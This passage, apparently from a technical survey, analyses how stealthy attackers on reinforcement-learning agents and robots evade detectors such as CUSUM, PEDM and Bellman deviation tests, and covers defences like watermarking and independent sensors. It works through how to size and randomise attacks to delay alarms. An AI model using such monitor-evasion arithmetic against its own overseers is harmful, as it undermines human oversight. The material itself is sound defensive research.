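In the one-step task from Franzmeyer and colleagues, an attacker who always shows the wrong state cuts the victim's average return from 1 to 0. This also swaps the probabilities of the two observations, 1/3 and 2/3, which gives a divergence of 0.23. After one round, the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed attack must therefore add up to at least 0.66. The best simple rule, to raise an alarm on seeing the normally rarer state, makes each error a third of the time, for a total of 0.67. After 21 rounds, raising an alarm if that state appeared in most of them reduces each error rate to about 6%.

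The more careful attacker, who leaves the victim with 1/6, keeps the normal probabilities, so the divergence is zero and observing more rounds doesn't help detection. To keep those probabilities, the attacker has to do slightly less harm.

### How long detection takes

For an attack that leaves some evidence at every step, what matters is how long it takes to raise an alarm. If $N$ is the average number of steps between false alarms and $D$ is now the divergence per step, a classical law due to Gary Lorden gives the shortest possible average delay as roughly

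$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln N}{D}$$

When $N$, the average number of steps between false alarms, is large, CUSUM comes close to the minimum possible detection delay of about $\ln N/D$ steps, where $D$ is the average evidence of the attack per step. If the residuals follow a bell curve and the attack shifts their average by $\delta$ standard deviations, then $D=\delta^2/2$. With $N=1{,}000$, a shift of one standard deviation takes about $6.9/0.5=14$ steps to detect. A shift a tenth as large gives a hundredth of the evidence per step, so it takes about 1,400 steps to detect.

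The figure of 1,400 can't be right, because this detector raises an alarm every 1,000 steps on average even when nothing is wrong. Lorden's law assumes that the shift stays the same size as $N$ grows. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study an attacker who knows $N$ and makes the shift smaller when $N$ is larger. For a CUSUM with threshold $c$ and a small shift, they prove that

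$$N\approx\frac{e^{c}-c-1}{D}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{delay}\approx\frac{e^{-c}+c-1}{D}$$

For large shifts these formulas are only approximations, though statisticians have long used them.

Suppose the hospital robot's sideways movement normally has a standard deviation of 1 cm per step, and an attacker tilts the floor so that the robot also drifts left. The table uses $N=1{,}000$. The last column is the drift per step multiplied by the delay from the newer formulas.

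| Drift per step | Delay by Lorden's law | Delay by the newer formulas | Total drift at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 14 steps | 10 steps | 10 cm |
| 0.1 cm | 1,400 steps | 240 steps | 24 cm |
| 0.01 cm | 138,000 steps | 820 steps | 8 cm |

With a drift of 0.01 cm per step, the alarm comes after 820 steps instead of 1,000, so it gives the operator almost no information. But an attacker who wants to move the robot as far as possible does best with a drift of about 0.1 cm per step, because a smaller drift moves the robot too slowly and a larger one is detected too soon.

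Reducing false alarms lets this attacker cause a larger total drift. If the operator raises the threshold until false alarms come once in a million steps, the attacker can drift about 32 times more slowly for 1,000 times as long, and the total drift grows from 24 cm to nearly 8 metres. Ramtin and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an attacker covert if the detection delay grows in proportion to $N$. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) studies the same kind of attacker against a detector that monitors continuously.

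These delays are for a CUSUM tuned in advance to the size of the shift, and a real one would usually be slower. But the total drift is calculated as if nothing corrects the robot's course. A robot that can see the corridor walls would steer back towards the middle, so the drift wouldn't accumulate.

Patil and colleagues work out the best attack on a machine that moves in continuous time. Their attacker adds a push to natural disturbances such as wind, and the divergence is half the average squared push, added up over the run. Halving the push therefore cuts the divergence to a quarter, but typically cuts the harm only by about half. The best push points in whichever direction raises the expected future cost fastest. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) summarises simulations in which such attacks degraded the performance of a steered vehicle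 and a cruise control system while remaining hard to detect. A controller that planned for the attacks could counteract them.

### False observations that obey the expected dynamics

Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack illusory if it minimises the victim's return while keeping the divergence below a chosen limit. In their perfect version, the divergence is zero and the victim is in effect acting in a simulation. The attacker shows it a false starting state, chosen using symmetries of the task, and then calculates what would have followed from that state, given the victim's actions. The victim sees the system responding exactly as it should even as the real system goes wrong.

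They also trained attackers to stay below a small nonzero limit on four simulated control tasks. The victims used PEDM, the standard detector from the benchmarks, with a CUSUM rule set to raise a false alarm in 3% of clean episodes. The detector caught two conventional observation attacks nearly every time but rarely caught the illusory ones. The attacker knew the true transition function, and the researchers had adjusted the limit in each task to the detector's sensitivity, so the attack was adaptive.

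Ten people also watched videos of two of the tasks and judged whether the system was the same as in a clean introductory video. They usually spotted the conventional attacks but flagged illusory attacks about as often as clean runs. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference.

### What changes when the agent sees the true state

Illusory attacks change observations, and their most worrying property doesn't fully carry over to attacks on dynamics. Suppose the agent sees the complete true state and its reward depends only on the states it sees and the actions it chooses. Let $G(h)$ be the total reward for history $h$. The agent's expected return is then

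$$J=\sum_h \rho(h)\,G(h)$$

An attack that leaves $\rho$ unchanged also leaves $J$ unchanged, so under these conditions a perfectly undetectable dynamics attack does not reduce the agent's expected return. The victim in the one-step task could lose reward without seeing anything unusual only because its reward depended on a state that the attacker had hidden.

A small divergence also limits the damage. If the return from one run lies between 0 and $G_{\max}$, an attack can lower the average return by at most $G_{\max}\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the divergence for the whole run. For a delivery worth up to 10 and a divergence of 0.02, the loss is at most 1 per delivery. But the attacker can repeat the attack on every delivery. With one false alarm per 1,000 deliveries, the formulas above give a detection delay of about 110 deliveries.

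An attacker has several ways around the result:

- The agent's state may leave out something that matters, such as the second recipient that the fake Postmark server added to every email.
- The attacker can falsify observations as well as change the dynamics, as Stuxnet did. The history can then look normal while the machinery breaks.
- The harm can be slow or rare. If an attacker doubles a robot's chance of falling downstairs from 1 in 1,000 trips to 1 in 500, it will fall twice in 1,000 trips on average instead of once, which is hard to tell from bad luck.
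- The attacker can poison the reference model during training, as SWAAP does. The detector then compares the agent's history with the wrong dynamics.

The result also covers only the policy the agent is following, so changes to actions it never takes can stay hidden until an emergency.

### Attacks on the action channel

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, study an inventory management problem that is close to the fully observed case. The attacker replaces the victim's actions before they reach the environment. The victim sees the true states but not the replacements, and it calculates its reward from the states it sees and the actions it chose.

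The evidence available to the victim at each step is the average divergence between the attacked and normal distributions of the next state:

$$I=\mathbb E_{s,a}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P'(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

The average runs over the states and actions that occur under attack. This rate takes the place of $D$ in Lorden's law, so halving it doubles the shortest possible delay. The attacker looks for the most harmful replacements that keep $I$ below a limit.

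The best attack is usually randomized. Suppose the hospital robot normally slips on 10% of its steps. An attacker who raises this to 50% gives the detector 0.51 units of evidence per step. If the attacker interferes on only half the steps, chosen at random, the robot slips on 30% of them overall. This halves the extra slips but cuts the evidence to 0.15 units per step, less than a third of what it was.

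Russo and Proutiere compared their attack with one that only limits how far each order can differ from the one the victim placed. Both did similar damage in the inventory simulation, but Russo and Proutiere's attack took about three times as long to detect, so keeping each change small doesn't necessarily make an attack stealthy.

The detectors in this experiment had the unusual advantage of access to the true transition function. The CUSUM detector also had the exact change the attack made to that function, while a second detector estimated the change. The results therefore show that an attacker can delay even an ideal detector. A detector with a learned model would probably do worse, because the model's errors could hide part of the attack.

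### Bellman deviation detection

An agent without a world model can check whether its rewards and values are still consistent with each other. Rani and Franceschetti's test for this is called Bellman deviation detection. In their setting, the attacker first learns a model of the system by watching it, then takes control of the real system and sends the agent false states generated by the model.

The agent has an estimate $\hat Q(s,a)$ of the total reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat V(s)$ is the estimate for the best action there. After each step, it calculates

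$$d=\hat Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\hat V(s')$$

which is the expected reward minus the reward received and the discounted value of the next state. It averages $d$ separately for each state and action, which removes the effect of chance. If $\epsilon$ is the largest error in $\hat Q$, the averages should stay within $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$ of zero when there is no attack. The agent raises an alarm if any of them goes beyond that.

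Errors in the attacker's model shift the averages. Rani and Franceschetti call the size of this shift the value drift, and prove that the test is certain to work in the long run only if the smallest drift over all states and actions satisfies

$$\text{value drift}>2(1+\gamma)\,\epsilon$$

One $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$ term accounts for the threshold, and the other accounts for the agent's own error, which may cancel part of the drift. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.5, the drift must exceed 1.9. If the attacker interferes only half the time, the drift must exceed 3.8. An attacker with a perfect model causes no drift, so the test can't detect the attack.

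The agent therefore has to know its environment better than the attacker does. Rani and Franceschetti prove that the learning time the agent needs grows in proportion to the attacker's learning time, and that no detection method can do better than proportional growth. But the agent's learning time also grows with $(1+\gamma)^2/(1-\gamma)^3$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Their simulation, a random walk over 11 positions, used a discount factor of 0.4. At 0.9, which gives more weight to distant rewards, this expression is about 400 times larger.

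#### The same test with true observations

The test should also work when an attacker changes the dynamics but not the observations. The altered transition function then takes the place of the attacker's model. If it causes no value drift at the states and actions the agent visits, the old values still satisfy the Bellman equation there, so the agent's return hasn't changed. Any attack that lowers the return must therefore cause drift at some state and action the agent visits.

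Small drifts can add up to a large loss of value. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, so a state's value is at most 10. An attack can lower that value from 10 to 0 with a drift of only 1 per step, since $1/(1-0.9)=10$. With an error of 0.5 in $\hat Q$, the guarantee starts at a drift of 1.9 per step, so it doesn't cover even this attack. Reducing the error to 0.05 lowers the threshold to 0.19, but an attack could still lower the value by up to 1.9 without reaching it. The test might raise an alarm in these cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

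### Defences that give the agent an advantage

The detectors so far only watch. Control engineers have also developed active defences, which give the defender information that the attacker lacks.

#### Secret watermarks

In a replay attack, the attacker records normal sensor readings and plays them back while the real system does something else. The recording is genuine, so it can look plausible. Dynamic watermarking counters this by adding small secret random changes to the agent's commands. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) explains the idea with a simple system:

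$$y_{t+1}=a\,y_t+b\,(u_t+e_t)+w_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the normal command, $e_t$ the watermark and $w_t$ natural noise. If the hospital robot secretly adds 1 cm to one command and subtracts 2 cm from the next, an untampered odometer will reflect both changes, while a recording from yesterday will reflect yesterday's changes instead.

*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) combines watermarks with a learned world model. In the paper's simulation, a robot arm guided by camera images reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm. The world model predicts a compressed version of the next images from the watermarked commands, and a version of CUSUM adds up the residuals. The system then calculates the probability of an attack.

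The system detected the replay in 29 of 30 episodes with the watermark and in none of 30 without it. With the watermark, the median detection time was 1.23 seconds. In the remaining episode, the system raised a false alarm before the replay began. The watermark also caused false alarms in 6 of 30 clean episodes, up from none. In a separate test under replay, the robot came within 3 cm of the human arm in 20 of 30 episodes. When a supervisor stopped the robot after a sustained warning, that number fell to zero.

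Parameshwaran and colleagues assume that the attacker can't learn the watermark and that the sensors in the robot's joints are trustworthy. But an attacker who intercepts the motor commands sees the watermark's effect on them, and with a good enough model could generate false readings to match. The watermark also makes control less precise, because the robot deliberately deviates from its best commands. *DynaMark* (2025), a related method for industrial machine tools, learns when to make the watermark stronger or weaker to limit this loss of precision.

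Watermarks help less against an attacker who changes only the dynamics. If someone oils the floor and leaves the odometer alone, the readings are genuine, and an ordinary residual shows the slip. A watermark's random commands may still help by exposing changes that the robot's usual behaviour would never reveal.

#### Moving targets and baiting

A moving-target defence keeps changing some part of the system or the detector so the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. *Resource-Aware Stealthy Attacks in Vehicle Platoons* (2025) recommends this for groups of vehicles that drive close together. Some attacks on these groups leave the residual unaffected, and they would be harder to design if the residual's formula kept changing. The defence depends on the attacker not discovering the current version in time. It also adds complexity, since the defender needs an accurate model and a suitable threshold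 for every version.

Rani and Franceschetti also list baiting as a defence against attackers who know the system well. The defender plants misleading information, such as a false value for the robot's wheel size, so that an attack designed around it produces an unusual residual. This works only if the attacker believes the bait, and an attacker who can measure the real system may not. The defender must also keep the true value secret from outsiders without confusing the people who maintain the robot.

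#### Independent sensors

A sensor that the attacker can't reach brings the agent closer to the fully observed case, in which harm always leaves evidence. *Detection of Network and Sensor Cyber-Attacks in Platoons of Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) proves that a vehicle can detect the attacks studied in the paper if its measurement of relative speed hasn't been falsified. If the attacker can falsify that measurement too, some attacks become undetectable.

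For the hospital robot, a ceiling camera on a separate network could show a slow drift that is too small to notice at any single step. This defence needs no secret, but it assumes that the attacker can't tamper with both sources. The hospital also has to buy, calibrate and protect the camera, which covers only the area in its view.

### Tests against adaptive attackers

Some researchers have tested detectors against attacks designed to evade them, but these attacks usually falsify observations or records. For example, *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) designed sensing attacks that push a simulated car out of its lane and tested them against CUSUM and another standard detector. The next table compares the tests most relevant to dynamics-based detectors. Its last row comes from *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017).

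| Test | What the attacker changed | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | Observations | PEDM with CUSUM | Rarely detected |
| Hu and colleagues (SWAAP) | Stored transition records | Residuals with CUSUM | Detection close to chance |
| Russo and Proutiere | Executed actions | Ideal CUSUM, and one that estimates the attack | Detected about three times later |
| *Exploiting Physical Dynamics* | Position readings or driving speed | Residuals from a mobile robot | Changes had to stay very small |

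The mobile-robot study is the most encouraging for defenders. To avoid an alarm, an attacker had to keep false position readings within 2 cm of the truth and changes in speed below 6 mm per second. Over a minute, that change in speed would move the robot at most 36 cm off course, and the controller kept correcting the robot's position, so the error didn't build up. The study concludes that an attacker who stays below these limits can't do much harm. It also argues that an attacker who keeps switching targets to confuse the detector would fail, because the detection delay is short.

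Those limits depend on the robot's sensors and the detector's settings. The study measured only how small a change had to be to go undetected. It didn't train an attacker to find the most harmful sequence of small changes, or to time them for moments when the robot was close to a hazard, and the walking-robot experiments showed how much such timing can matter.

A detector designed for a particular attack can catch it when a standard detector doesn't. In *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems* (2024), a standard detector missed two kinds of stealthy attack, and detectors built for each kind caught them. But the attacks didn't change in response to the new detectors, which may have succeeded only because the defender designed them after the attacks were fixed.

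No published study appears to test a learned dynamics-based detector, such as PEDM or ACTI, against an attacker who changes the real dynamics and optimises those changes to avoid detection. An experimenter could build such a test from existing parts by giving a learned adversary control of the forces or friction in a simulator, rewarding it for harming the agent, and penalising it whenever the detector's score approached the threshold. The experimenter would then have to retrain the detector on the resulting attacks and train a new adversary against it, because detecting the old attacks would be weak evidence that the detector could catch new ones.
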